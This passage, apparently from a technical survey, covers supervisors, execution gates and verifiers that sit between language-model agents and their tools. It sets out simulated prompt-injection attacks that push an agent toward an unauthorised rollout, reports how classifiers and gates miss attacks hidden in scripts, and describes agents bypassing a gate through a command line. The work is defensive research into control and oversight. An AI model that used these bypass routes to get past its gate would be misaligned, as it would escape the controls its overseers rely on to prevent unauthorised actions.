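That success depends on the unrealistic assumption that the supervisor can stop a rollout from completing. The deployment servers complete it on their own, so a realistic model must treat completion as uncontrollable. An incident can then freeze releases midway through a rollout, which still completes and puts the release live during the freeze. The supervisor can't block either event, so it must never let a rollout start. Approvals become useless again, and the supervisor blocks them too.

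Blocking a human decision is hardly realistic either. If the reviewer's decision and the judgement of the test results are also uncontrollable, a review request may lead to an approval that nobody can use, so the agent must not request a review. Good test results then leave the agent with nothing to do, so it must not reach that point. The same reasoning removes markings all the way back to the initial one. Only the six finished markings remain, so no safe nonblocking supervisor exists.

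Every safe supervisor has to forbid the rollout, so neither a better language model nor a cleverer supervisor would help. The deployment system has to change. If "publish" is a separate action, a completed rollout stays staged, and the supervisor can block publication until the freeze ends. The supervisor then has to exclude only the two forbidden markings, which leaves 30 of 32. This is true whether or not it can block the review and the judgement. The backup example needed the same kind of change, so that an outside scheduler had to request a backup instead of starting it.

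This analysis identified the automatic completion as the cause before any agent ran. An engineer testing the one-phase system might have missed the problem for a long time, since it appears only when an incident happens during a rollout. But the net covers only one task, one reviewer and one slot in the change window, and the proof applies to a real deployment system only under the transfer assumptions.

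### A test with injected instructions

Gu and Zhu also simulated an attack on the release agent. A script replaced the language model and normally proposed the correct next step. Before each step, an injected instruction made the script propose starting the rollout immediately, with a probability that they varied from 0 to 0.5. When no injection occurred, the script proposed a legitimate step two positions too early with probability 0.15. They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting, with at most 60 proposals per episode.

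They compared three arrangements:

- With no gate, every proposal went straight to its tool.
- A classifier blocked each injected proposal with a fixed probability and never blocked any other. In one version it missed 10% of the injected proposals, and in another 30%.
- The net applied the admission rule and made no attempt to detect injections.

Without any injections, about 15% of episodes under the first two arrangements still ended in an unauthorised deployment, because the script skipped the required review request with probability 0.15 and started the rollout without an approval. The classifier allowed this because nothing about the proposal was malicious. As injections became more frequent, the classifier reduced the number of unauthorised deployments but did not eliminate them. Each unauthorised deployment also ended its episode as a failure.

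With the net, no unauthorised deployments occurred at any injection rate, and the script completed every task. Besides the injected proposals, the net blocked about 1.5 harmless but premature ones per episode.

The zero follows from the design, because a rollout cannot start without an approval token, however many episodes are run. The simulation is more informative about the classifier, whose errors accumulate over repeated attempts.

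The assumed error rates are plausible. The classifier that Anthropic built for its coding agent missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In the real cases, the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, so the 17% does not directly measure how often the classifier misses prompt injection. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, whereas the simulated one never blocks a harmless proposal and so performs better than the real one in that respect.

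The test also covered only part of the gate. No incident occurred, and the injected instruction was always for a rollout that the net did not enable, so the supervisor never had to block anything. Because the proposals came from a script, the test shows what each arrangement does after an attacker has taken over the model, but it does not measure how often attackers succeed.

The perfect completion rate is the least certain result, because the script always continues with the workflow after a refusal. A real model may repeat the refused call, try another route or give up.

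### How models react to refusals

Sankar and colleagues put a different gate between five Qwen models and the tools of simulated customer-service desks. When the gate returned only a notice that the call had not run, it blocked 983 calls, which were attempts at 620 distinct actions. The models later met the missing requirement and completed the action in 34 cases (5.5%). When the notice also identified the broken rule and included a hint, the gate blocked 719 calls for 526 actions, and the models later completed 48 of those actions (9.1%).

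Recovery rates were low partly because the desk's rules forbade some of the refused actions whatever the model did next, so there was nothing to recover. Overall task success fell only from 72.7% without a gate to 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with explanations. The drop with explanations was not statistically significant.

Results were worse in another experiment, in which *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two smaller models on airline and retail tasks with a verifier that could reject their actions. In episodes with at least one rejection, the models completed the task at most 21% of the time, and almost never in the more complex retail episodes. Runs with a verifier also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as runs without one. But the verifier was not a strict gate, because it was a language model and the system accepted the last proposal anyway after three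 failed attempts in one turn. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) rates the certainty of the finding as very low because it comes from a single study.

In *TACT-Bench* (2026), by contrast, when one guard blocked a call, 91.7% of episodes still ended in the state that the benchmark marks as safe. Nearly all of these episodes involved an attacker, and in such episodes a safe ending does not necessarily mean that the model completed the task. How well a model copes with refusals evidently depends on the model, the task and how coping is defined.

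### Why a stricter supervisor can cause fewer refusals

In a factory, a refused event does not happen, but a language model may propose again after a refusal. Each new proposal takes another inference call (one execution of the model), which takes time and money. Gu and Zhu therefore measure how much a supervisor hinders an agent, which they call its intrusiveness, by the expected number of refusals or inference calls until the agent's run ends.

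The maximally permissive supervisor refuses as little as possible at each marking, but it is not always the least intrusive. For example, an agent at the start can go directly to its goal or enter a room. The room is safe and has an exit to the goal, but inside it the agent may also propose a dangerous action, which the supervisor must refuse.

At the start, the agent proposes to enter the room with probability a and to go directly to the goal with probability 1 − a. In the room, it proposes the dangerous action with probability b and the exit with probability 1 − b. After a refusal, it proposes again with the same probabilities.

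The maximally permissive supervisor lets the agent into the room, since nothing bad has happened yet. The first inference call always succeeds. With probability a, the agent is then in the room, where it needs 1/(1 − b) calls on average before it proposes the exit. The expected number of calls is

1 + a/(1 − b)

A stricter supervisor refuses to let the agent into the room. The agent keeps proposing until it chooses the direct route, which takes on average

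1/(1 − a)

calls. The stricter supervisor needs fewer calls exactly when b is greater than a. If an agent enters the room half the time, so that a = 0.5, the averages are:

| Probability b of the dangerous proposal | Calls, maximally permissive | Calls, stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 51 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 501 | 2 |

As b approaches 1, the ratio between the two grows without limit. Such an agent is plausible, because an injected instruction in its input may make it request the same forbidden action repeatedly. Counting only refusals gives a similar result, with averages of ab/(1 − b) and a/(1 − a), and the stricter supervisor is better when b(2 − a) > 1.

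Real systems do not let an agent try 501 times. If a run may use at most N inference calls, the difference between the supervisors appears as failed tasks rather than extra calls. The agent runs out of calls with probability a·b^(N−1) under the permissive supervisor and a^N under the stricter one. For a = 0.5, b = 0.99 and N = 20, these probabilities are 41% and about one in a million.

Anthropic's coding agent stops and asks a human after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. Under this rule, the agent in the example would need human help in 49% of runs with the permissive supervisor and in 12.5% with the stricter one.

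### Choosing what else to refuse

Gu and Zhu show how to find the best additional refusals for any bounded net, given an estimate of how likely the agent is to propose each action at each marking. Let J(M) be the lowest expected cost of finishing from marking M that any safe nonblocking supervisor can achieve. Suppose that a transition leads from M to M′ and that the ordinary supervisor permits it. The least-intrusive supervisor refuses it exactly when

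c + J(M′) > 1 + J(M)

The left side is the cost of admitting the proposal and continuing from M′, and the right side is the cost of refusing once and continuing from M. The number c is 1 if the designer counts all inference calls and 0 if the designer counts only refusals. When two supervisors have the same cost, this rule gives the one that permits more.

In the room example with c = 1, the rule refuses entry exactly when b is greater than a, matching the direct comparison. For larger nets, standard methods for sequential decisions compute J in time polynomial in the number of reachable markings, so state explosion limits this calculation as it limits the search for a safe supervisor. If the agent's probabilities depend only on the marking, a supervisor that also remembered earlier proposals could not do better.

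### Running the security scan first

In a more practical example, the release agent can safely run the tests and the security scan in either order. Suppose the agent tends to request the rollout as soon as the tests pass, before the scan has run. The net blocks each of these requests because there is no approval, but each one still uses an inference call.

Gu and Zhu assume that before either check has run, the agent proposes the tests or the scan with probability 0.425 each, and something useless with probability 0.15. If only the scan has run, the agent proposes the tests with probability 0.85. If only the tests have run, the agent makes a premature request with probability h and otherwise proposes the scan.

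The supervisor can refuse the tests until the scan has run. The agent then has to propose one particular check first, where either would have done before. This adds

1/0.425 − 1/0.85 = 20/17 ≈ 1.18

refusals on average. In return, the agent never reaches the marking where it makes premature requests. Without the restriction, it would reach that marking in half of all runs and need 1/(1 − h) calls there to propose the scan. In the other order, it needs only 1/0.85 = 20/17 calls to propose the tests. The average saving is therefore

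½ · (1/(1 − h) − 20/17)

The saving exceeds the cost when 1/(1 − h) > 60/17, or h > 43/60 (about 0.72). Above this threshold, the least-intrusive supervisor makes the scan run first. One monitor place can enforce this order. It starts empty, the scan puts a token into it, and the tests take the token out.

The table shows how many refusals premature requests add to an average run:

| Premature requests | Ordinary supervisor | Least-intrusive supervisor |
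|---|---|---|
| after the tests only, h = 0.9 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| after the tests only, h = 0.98 | 24.4 | 1.2 |
| after either check, h = 0.9 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

If the agent is equally impatient after either check, changing their order achieves nothing, and the supervisor doesn't restrict it. The threshold of 43/60 depends on assumed probabilities that nobody measured on a real model, and another agent would have a different threshold.

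The calculation also treats an aborted rollout as being as good as a published one. If the designer assigns a penalty to aborting, the supervisor's choice changes only when that penalty exceeds the equivalent of about 6.3 refusals. The supervisor then refuses to abort a rollout caught by a freeze, so the release waits until the freeze ends. The threshold for running the scan first does not change.

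### When the estimate is wrong

An engineer will rarely know an agent's probabilities exactly. Errors in the estimates cannot make the system unsafe, because the least-intrusive supervisor only removes actions from those that the safe supervisor already permits. However, they can increase the number of calls the agent needs. Suppose the agent in the room example almost always enters the room and then almost always leaves properly, with a = 0.99 and b = 0.01. An engineer who estimates a = 0.5 and b = 0.99 will choose the stricter supervisor. The agent will then need 100 calls on average, instead of 2 under the permissive supervisor.

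Errors could also keep a run from finishing. For example, if an agent never proposed the direct route, a supervisor that closed the room would leave the agent at the start forever. Gu and Zhu rule this out by requiring that both the estimate and the real agent give a positive probability to every action the safe supervisor permits.

The assumption that an agent's probabilities stay the same after a refusal is harder to defend. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) studied how models react when a search tool refuses to answer a question that its documents cannot settle. Two Qwen models and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 declined to answer in 24.4% of cases with an ordinary search tool and in 83.7% when the tool refused. For Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the figure rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. A formula based on constant probabilities may therefore suit one model and fail for another.

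*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that once refusals influence an agent's later proposals, records of the agent running without a gate may not be enough to predict how it will behave with one. The engineer should therefore estimate the probabilities from runs in which the gate is active, and estimate them again after changing the supervisor.

Gu and Zhu's formulas also require that the agent does not know which actions the supervisor permits, because it could otherwise adapt its proposals. This secrecy improves security too, since an attacker could learn protected information from refusals. But it can lead to more blocked calls. In Sankar and colleagues' experiment, naming the broken rule and adding a hint reduced the number of blocked calls by 27%.

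A compromise is to show the agent which actions the net currently enables, without revealing which of them the supervisor would refuse. The cost formulas remain valid because this list does not depend on the supervisor's choices. The list would not help in the room, where the net enables the dangerous action. It might help the release agent, because it omits premature rollouts, unless an injected instruction makes the agent ignore the list.

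## Other execution gates for language-model agents

Gu and Zhu's gate has a record of past events and a supervisor computed before the agent starts. Most other gates lack one or both. A stateless gate checks each call on its own. A stateful gate also takes earlier events into account, but usually blocks a call only if that call would itself break a rule. Such gates are easier to build because they need rules but no model of everything that can happen.

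### Why a gate needs a memory

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give an example with a confidential inventory and a public status report. An agent runs three commands:

1. It uploads the report to an outside site.
2. It copies the inventory over the report.
3. It uploads the report again, using exactly the same command as before.

A stateless gate cannot distinguish the first upload, which is harmless, from the second, which leaks the inventory. Similarly, an output filter cannot distinguish a safe "start backup" from an unsafe one.

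Several commercial gates are stateless. AWS offers a gateway that blocks every tool call unless a policy allows it. Developers write these policies in Cedar, a language designed for analysis by a solver. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the solver flags policies that allow too much or too little, and conditions that nothing can satisfy. NVIDIA's OpenShell limits which files and network hosts an agent can reach. Sistla and colleagues report that OpenShell's solver checks policy containment, which is whether one policy allows everything that another allows. An administrator can use this to confirm that a new policy grants no more access than an approved one. These proofs cover all possible requests, which testing cannot do, but only one request at a time, so they would not reveal the leak.

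AWS's Dogwood extends Cedar with conditions that depend on earlier calls. InfoQ (2026) reports that the gate must therefore keep a log, that checking a call can take longer as the log grows, and that policies using the new conditions lose Cedar's automated analysis. A policy that is correct for calls made in sequence can also fail when an agent makes several at once, as the inhibitor arcs failed when two machines checked them simultaneously.

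### One rule as a formula and as a net

Designers often write rules about the order of events in temporal logic. In this notation, G means "always", F means "eventually" and ¬ means "not". The formula a W b, read "a weak until b", requires a to hold until b happens, or forever if b never happens. The rule "back up before delete" is then

¬delete W backup

The ordinary "until", written U, also requires b to happen, so if U replaced W, an agent that deletes nothing would still have to make a backup.

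In a Petri net, the "backup" transition puts a token in the place "backed up", and a permit arc runs from that place to the "delete" transition. The net and the formula allow the same sequences. Both allow any number of deletions after a single backup, no matter how much the data has changed since, so a designer may want a stricter rule.

One option is to require a new backup for each deletion. With N for "at the next step, if there is one", the formula is

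(¬delete W backup) ∧ G(delete → N(¬delete W backup))

In the net, "delete" now consumes the token in "backed up", which can hold only one. If it could hold more, two backups in a row would permit two deletions. Neither a finite automaton nor a formula of this kind can enforce such a counting rule without a limit on the count.

Another option is to require a backup made since the last change to the data:

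(¬delete W backup) ∧ G(write → (¬delete W backup))

The net for this rule has two places, "current" and "outdated", which share one token. A backup moves the token to "current", a write moves it to "outdated", and "delete" tests "current". "Backup" and "write" each need two copies so that they can fire whichever place holds the token.

| Sequence | Any earlier backup | One backup per deletion | Backup since the last write |
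|---|---|---|---|
| delete, backup | deletion refused | deletion refused | deletion refused |
| backup, delete | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| backup, delete, delete | allowed | second deletion refused | allowed |
| backup, write, delete | allowed | allowed | deletion refused |

Every version must check that the backup succeeded and that it is of the same database the agent wants to delete. Because a backup can fail, the uncontrollable transition "backup succeeded" produces the token in the net, and the call that starts the backup does not. A coloured token can carry the database's name, but a plain temporal formula has no variables to hold it. *MENTOR* (2026) handles both details in temporal logic. It distinguishes a booking call from a booking whose result confirms success, and it fills in names such as the origin and destination when the call arrives.

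### Checking a workflow before it runs

Many frameworks let developers lay out an agent's work as a graph whose nodes are model calls, tools and human reviews. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph from four such frameworks and checks it before deployment. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them, so the replies silently disappear. A gate on tool calls would not detect this, because the agent never does anything forbidden. Agentproof finds the dead end and prints the path that leads to it.

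Agentproof checks that a human reviews every use of a sensitive tool by deleting the review nodes from the workflow graph and searching from the start. Any sensitive tool that the search still finds can be reached without review. Agentproof turns each rule about order into a finite automaton and explores all reachable pairs of a workflow node and an automaton state. The largest such search in the tests covered 24 pairs. The six structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes.

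Xavier and colleagues wrote the 18 test workflows themselves and included known mistakes. Agentproof found that five had structural faults and ten had no human review, although some of those ten arguably needed none. These figures show that the tool can find planted faults, but they don't measure how common such faults are in practice.

The search follows paths that visit one node at a time, although the frameworks can run branches in parallel, so it cannot find a race such as the one between agent A and the backup. It can also raise false alarms. Suppose a deployment waits for two parallel branches, one for automated tests and one for human review. When the check deletes the review node, it still finds a path through the tests, so it reports an unguarded deployment that cannot happen. A Petri net would put a token in each branch and require both tokens before deployment.

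Agentproof's rule language has seven forms, and one of its sample policies shows how easily a formula can go wrong. The policy is meant to require approval for deployments, and reads

deploy → F approve

Agentproof's definition requires an approval after each deployment and before the next one, so the sequence "deploy, approve" satisfies it. A place with capacity one enforces the same rule if it starts with a token, each deployment takes the token, and each approval puts it back. The intended rule also requires approval before the first deployment, so the place must start empty. A workflow could therefore pass Agentproof's check with a valid proof and still make its first deployment without approval.

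### Checking each call against its history

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks temporal rules before each tool call. Each rule is a contract with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. For example, the agent must keep refunds within the authorised limit, provided that another service supplies valid authorisations. If something goes wrong, the contract shows whether the environment or the agent failed. ContrAgent keeps its automata small by storing counters for calls and amounts separately. It blocks any call that would permanently violate a guarantee, and sends the model a message explaining which rule the call would have broken and what to do instead.

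They tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 280 customer-service tasks from the SOPBench benchmark. In each task, a written procedure either permits or forbids the customer's request.

| Arrangement | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| no rules | 91% | 32% | none |
| rules in the model's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
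| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The judge model is also a gate, since it can block a call before it runs. It was as safe as ContrAgent here but prevented most of the permitted work. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, correct blocking fell to 45% under written instructions but stayed at 98% under ContrAgent. Written instructions also worked worse on tasks with ten or more constraints, where the model completed only 18% of the permitted tasks, compared with at least 77% under ContrAgent.

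SOPBench suits this method because it supplies each procedure as a graph of constraints, which Xiao and colleagues could translate directly. Few companies have their policies in that form, so for ordinary documents ContrAgent has a language model draft the formulas, then translates them back into plain language for a human to review.

They also replayed recorded prompt-injection attacks on 22 models. ContrAgent blocked a call with side effects if its target came from a tool's output, had not been named by the user and was not among the task's legitimate targets. The share of successful attacks fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. A version with rules learned from the recorded attacks reached 1.7%, but it was tested on those same attacks. Ray's warning about records made without a gate applies to both results, because the replay counts an attack as stopped at the first blocked call, whereas a live agent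 might try another route. Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent, and others affected only its written reply.

The same contracts can also be used to score finished runs. In another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 completed 25–60% of tasks in all four attempts, judging by the final state of the database. The figure fell to zero when the runs also had to be free of rule violations. Nearly all the successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, so the zero does not imply serious misconduct, but checking only the final state would miss these violations.

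*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes Agent-C, which intervenes earlier, while the model is still writing the call. Its rules use operators such as Before, After and Seq, and Agent-C translates them into first-order logic for the solver Z3. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C goes back and has the model write a compliant one. The model does not have to react to a refusal, but Agent-C needs control over how the model generates text.

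Each AgentSpec rule combines a triggering event, a condition on the current context and an action to take. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) cite results in which Agent-C achieved perfect compliance on retail and airline tasks and AgentSpec prevented unsafe executions in over 90% of cases with coding agents.

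Nguyen's *VerAct* also separates the model that proposes actions from a symbolic verifier, which checks them against constraints such as medication limits, financial thresholds and required earlier steps. Over 28,080 episodes with four language models, the system completed 80.1% of tasks without breaking a constraint, compared with 15.4% for generated-code guardrails. If the verifier checks the same constraints used for scoring, the absence of violations follows from the design, as in Gu and Zhu's simulation, so the success rate is more informative. Letting language models verify actions reduced performance by 41%, mainly because they confused the order of events or made arithmetic mistakes.

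### Judging a command by its effects

All these gates inspect the call, but a call such as "run this script" does not show what the script will do. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records its requests to the operating system. It holds back network traffic until it has checked the destination and contents. It infers a sequence of simple actions, such as "copy" and "upload", from these records. Tether makes the changes permanent if the policy allows every action and discards them otherwise.

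Each file has a confidentiality label: Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret. Copying a file also copies its label, so in the inventory example, the report becomes Sensitive at the second step and Tether blocks the second upload. The result is the same if the agent passes the data through ten temporary files first. Dogwood has only a log of events, so its policies must reconstruct the chain of copies and can follow it only up to a fixed length.

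Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their 24-rule policy for runs of any length. One is that Secret data never enters the agent's context, meaning the information the model has seen. The proof uses an inductive invariant, as the proof for the backup net did. Let T be the highest confidentiality label of anything in the context, and suppose that T is at most Sensitive:

- Of Tether's eleven actions, only reading a resource and receiving network data can change T.
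- The policy refuses both if the source is Secret.
- After a permitted action of this kind, the new T is the higher of the old T and the source's label, so it is still at most Sensitive.

A language model wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

They then replayed recorded runs of coding agents and compared Tether with an open-source version of auto mode, the classifier that Anthropic uses for its coding agent:

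| Gate | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| auto mode | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| auto mode with Tether's policy as text | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Auto mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run. Giving it the policy reduced false alarms but made it miss more attacks. Like the judge in the SOPBench test, Auto mode blocks actions before they run but still relies on judging their content.

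Tether's perfect score covers only the 344 attacks in which it can model every action, which leaves out attacks that use background processes or database queries. A language model also helped to refine the policy by testing drafts on the benchmark's own runs, and a policy written without access to those runs might do worse.

Even 4.7% is a high rate of false alarms if attacks are rare. With one attack in 1,000 runs, Tether would block about 47 harmless runs for each attack. In the test, 50 of the 74 false alarms involved changes to protected files that the task had not asked for, 7 involved undeclared hosts, and 17 involved reading confidential files, often because a search command had opened every file on the system.

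Some attacks break no rule about the flow of data, such as malicious code written into a file that the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues count 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other as requiring a check that judges content. Bensalem and colleagues argue more generally that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Their example is a care robot told to visit three rooms. Software can compare the plan with the instructions in advance, but the robot learns that one room is closed only from later observations, and it can control its speed only while moving.

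They concede that one component could make all the checks if it reproduced these stages internally. The argument therefore applies mainly to approving a plan once, and much less to a gate that checks every step with current information. Their proposed layers also limit the probability of failure but do not prove that unsafe states are unreachable. If each of three layers fails with probability at most 1%, the whole system fails with probability at most 3%, even if the failures are related.

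### Searching all orders of calls

AWS released a preview of Greenlight in early December 2026. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system that denies access by default. A language model drafts rules from a company's documents and records of tool calls, and a solver then looks for conflicts between the rules and for paths to resources the agent should not reach. After people approve the rules, software outside the agent enforces them on each call.

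The analyst Frank Dickson, quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says the solver checks every order in which the agent could call its tools. This amounts to a reachability analysis, and it appears to offer the kind of proof that Dogwood's rules lacked in August. It can find permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as reading customer records and sending email. The rules can also depend on what has already happened in the task.

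The proof assumes that tools report their results correctly. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", Greenlight accepts it. A rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover other spellings. Some checks also end without an answer. Dickson notes that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is the right one.

### Refusing a step before it leads to trouble

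A stateful gate can admit a call that breaks no rule but makes the task impossible to finish. Suppose an agent may send at most five emails and must confirm every refund by email. It has already sent five when it proposes a refund. The refund breaks neither rule, because the second rule, taken alone, still allows a later confirmation. ContrAgent checks each contract separately, so it would admit the refund and then block the confirmation.

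ContrAgent tests whether all contracts can hold together, and these two pass because both hold in, for example, a run without refunds. Nonblocking is a stronger requirement because it covers every reachable state. In a Petri net, the email limit is a monitor place with five tokens. The fixed-point algorithm removes every marking in which the agent owes a confirmation and that place is empty, so the supervisor refuses any refund that would lead to one.

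| System | What it remembers between calls | What a proof before the run can cover | Can refuse a harmless step that leads to a dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, OpenShell | nothing | every single request | no |
| Dogwood | a log of earlier calls | no automated analysis of its history rules | no |
| Agentproof, before deployment | position in the workflow and in each rule | every path through the workflow | no, but it reports dead ends |
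| ContrAgent | automaton states and counters | whether all rules can hold in some run | no |
| Tether | labels, context and privileges | chosen properties of runs of any length | no |
| Greenlight | earlier events in the task | every order of tool calls | not reported |
| Gu and Zhu's net | the marking | every sequence of firings | yes |

Computing such a supervisor for an agent with access to a command line would be difficult, even with Tether's short list of actions. The benchmark policy has four levels of confidentiality and two of integrity, so each file can have any of eight labels. The context has one of the same eight, and the agent has one of two privilege levels. Counting only the labels on the files' contents, a system with f files has

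2 · 8^(f+1)

possible states, or about 17 billion for ten files. The inductive proof that Secret data stays out of the context covers any number of files, but it does not tell the gate which steps would leave the agent unable to finish.

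## From the net to the running system

A supervisor keeps a net out of its forbidden markings, but an engineer wants to protect real files, servers and credentials. A correct proof about the net is of little use if the real system can do things that the net leaves out. Gu and Zhu therefore state four assumptions that connect the net to the running system, and prove that if all four hold, a supervisor that is safe on the net also keeps the running system safe.

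### The four assumptions

The state of a running system includes every file, message and credential, so nobody can list all its possible states. A marking records only a few facts, so many real states match the same marking. For example, a marking with one unused approval matches the system whatever the approved patch contains. The designer decides which real states match which markings. Gu and Zhu call a real state safe if the system has not executed any unauthorised action.

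| Assumption | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Initial correspondence | The real system starts in a state that matches the initial marking. | The net starts with an approval that no human gave. |
| Step simulation | When a real step fires a transition, the new state matches the new marking. When a step fires nothing, the state still matches the old marking. | The gate mistakes a call that deletes the production database for one that deletes a test copy. |
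| Safety reflection | Every real state that matches a permitted marking is safe. | The designer leaves a credential leak off the forbidden list. |
| Complete mediation, for actions | The agent's consequential actions run only after the gate admits them. | The agent calls the deployment service directly from a command line. |
| Complete mediation, for events | The gate learns of every outside event and fires a transition for it. | An incident freezes releases, but nobody tells the gate. |

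In each of these cases, the system can reach an unsafe state even when all the other assumptions hold, so all four are necessary.

The proof is an induction on the number of steps. After every step, the real state matches the marking, and the marking is one that the net can reach under the supervisor:

1. At the start, this is true by initial correspondence.
2. By complete mediation, the next step is an admitted action, an outside event that the gate records, or an internal step such as drafting text.
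3. For an action or event, the gate fires a transition that the supervisor permits or cannot refuse. The new marking is therefore still reachable under the supervisor, and by step simulation the new real state matches it.
4. For an internal step, the marking stays the same, and by step simulation the real state still matches it.

A safe supervisor never lets the net reach a forbidden marking, so by safety reflection every real state along the way is safe.

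Every real step needs a counterpart in the net, but the net may also contain steps that never happen in reality. A missing incident transition can make the supervisor unsafe, while an extra one makes it more restrictive than necessary.

For the same reason, the theorem carries safety over to the running system, but not the nonblocking property. In the release agent's net, a freeze can always end. If nobody lifts the real freeze, an approved release waits forever, even though the net contains a path to a finished run.

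Engineers have to satisfy the assumptions of initial correspondence and safety reflection when they write the net. For complete mediation of actions, they can put the agent in a sandbox and give the tools' credentials only to a trusted broker, so that the agent's direct calls to the tools fail. Step simulation depends on the gate's software. Gu and Zhu consider the most error-prone part to be the interface that translates proposals into transitions. It may have to distinguish two calls that have very different consequences but differ only in the name of a database.

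### Keeping the marking in step with reality

Real actions take time, and several can happen at once. Gu and Zhu derive three requirements from this.

The gate must process admissions and events one at a time. Otherwise, two agents could use the same approval, in the same kind of race as the one between agent A and the backup.

An admitted action must also take effect when its transition fires, with no outside event in between. Suppose the gate admits "publish" when there is no freeze, but the release takes 30 seconds to go live. If an incident freezes releases after 10 seconds, the release goes live during the freeze even though the gate's check was correct. The net represents a slow rollout with separate transitions for its start and completion, but "publish" has only one transition, so the real action must not leave time for a freeze to begin. The deployment service could ensure this by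 checking for a freeze and publishing in one indivisible operation.

A crash between an action and the firing of its transition causes a similar problem. If the rollout starts and the gate crashes before consuming the approval, the agent can use the approval again. Consuming the approval before the rollout starts is safer, because the worst outcome is then a lost approval. But for "stop backup" in the earlier example, it is safer to stop the backup before firing the transition, because otherwise an agent may begin to write while the backup is still running.

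Finally, the gate must fire an event in the net only after the event has occurred. If the gate ended a freeze in the net at the scheduled time, while engineers were still repairing the fault, it would allow a release too early.

### Events that nobody reports

A sandbox can force an agent's actions through the gate, but it cannot ensure that news of an incident reaches the gate. How an event reaches the gate depends on its source. The gate receives tool results because it makes the tool calls. Engineers can make human decisions take effect only through the gate's own authenticated interface. Other events, such as incidents and completed rollouts, reach the gate only if their source reports them over an authenticated channel.

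The gate can detect some errors from reported events. If an event matches no enabled uncontrollable transition, the gate stops admitting actions and calls a human. Suppose an agent bypasses the gate and starts a rollout from a command line. The deployment servers later report a completed rollout, but the net has none in progress, so the gate detects the mismatch. This is too late to prevent that rollout, but the gate can refuse further actions.

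An unreported incident gives no such warning. The net's token stays in "no freeze", and the gate keeps admitting releases. A late report doesn't raise an alarm either, because the incident transition is still enabled when the report arrives. If an incident begins at 14:00 but isn't reported until 14:05, and the gate publishes a release at 14:02, the gate's log shows a legitimate release followed by an incident.

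The gate must therefore receive notice of every such event before it admits the next action. Gu and Zhu suggest that it query the source of freezes before each release. This works only if no freeze can begin between the response and the release, and the gate should block the release if it receives no response.

A broader check may catch some of the remaining errors. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), proposes software that compares incoming observations with the mathematical model and reports anomalies. The software could detect a surge of server errors while the net shows no incident, provided someone has modelled how many errors are normal.

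### Harm that the guarantee does not cover

The theorem rules out unauthorised actions, but an authorised action can still do harm. An agent may send a permitted email to a recipient whom an attacker chose, or deploy a backdoored patch that passed the tests and human review. Preventing this depends on the tests, the reviewer and the validator that checks a call's arguments. Gu and Zhu do not analyse the validator. Refusals can also reveal protected information to an attacker who controls the agent.

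If the designer only redefined "safe" to exclude backdoors, safety reflection would fail, because the marking for a live release is the same whether or not the system has a backdoor. The designer could add a place that records whether the release contains a backdoor, but some event would have to put the right token there. If a scanner does this, the guarantee can be no more reliable than the scanner.

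### Who decides what is forbidden

Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and their assumptions, so people will have to audit these most carefully. A proof checker can verify a proof that no human has read, but it cannot tell whether the list of forbidden markings is complete. The programme is therefore developing tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

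Some prohibitions are easier to translate into a net than others. In an example that ARIA (2026) published, an AI system manages a delayed vaccine shipment whose container is warming up. It may look for the cheapest and fastest solution, but it must obey several absolute rules:

- It must never deliver a batch that has failed its quality assessment or still needs one.
- It must never divert stock from a higher-priority destination to a lower-priority one.
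- It must never choose an intervention that increases the risk of the vaccine getting too warm.

The first rule forbids certain coloured tokens in the place "delivered". A guard can enforce the second by comparing the two destinations' priorities. The third rule compares the risks of different actions, so the system needs a forecast as well as a record of the current state. The same example allows all these rules to be certified "up to probability ε", which permits a small chance of failure and is therefore a weaker guarantee than unreachability.

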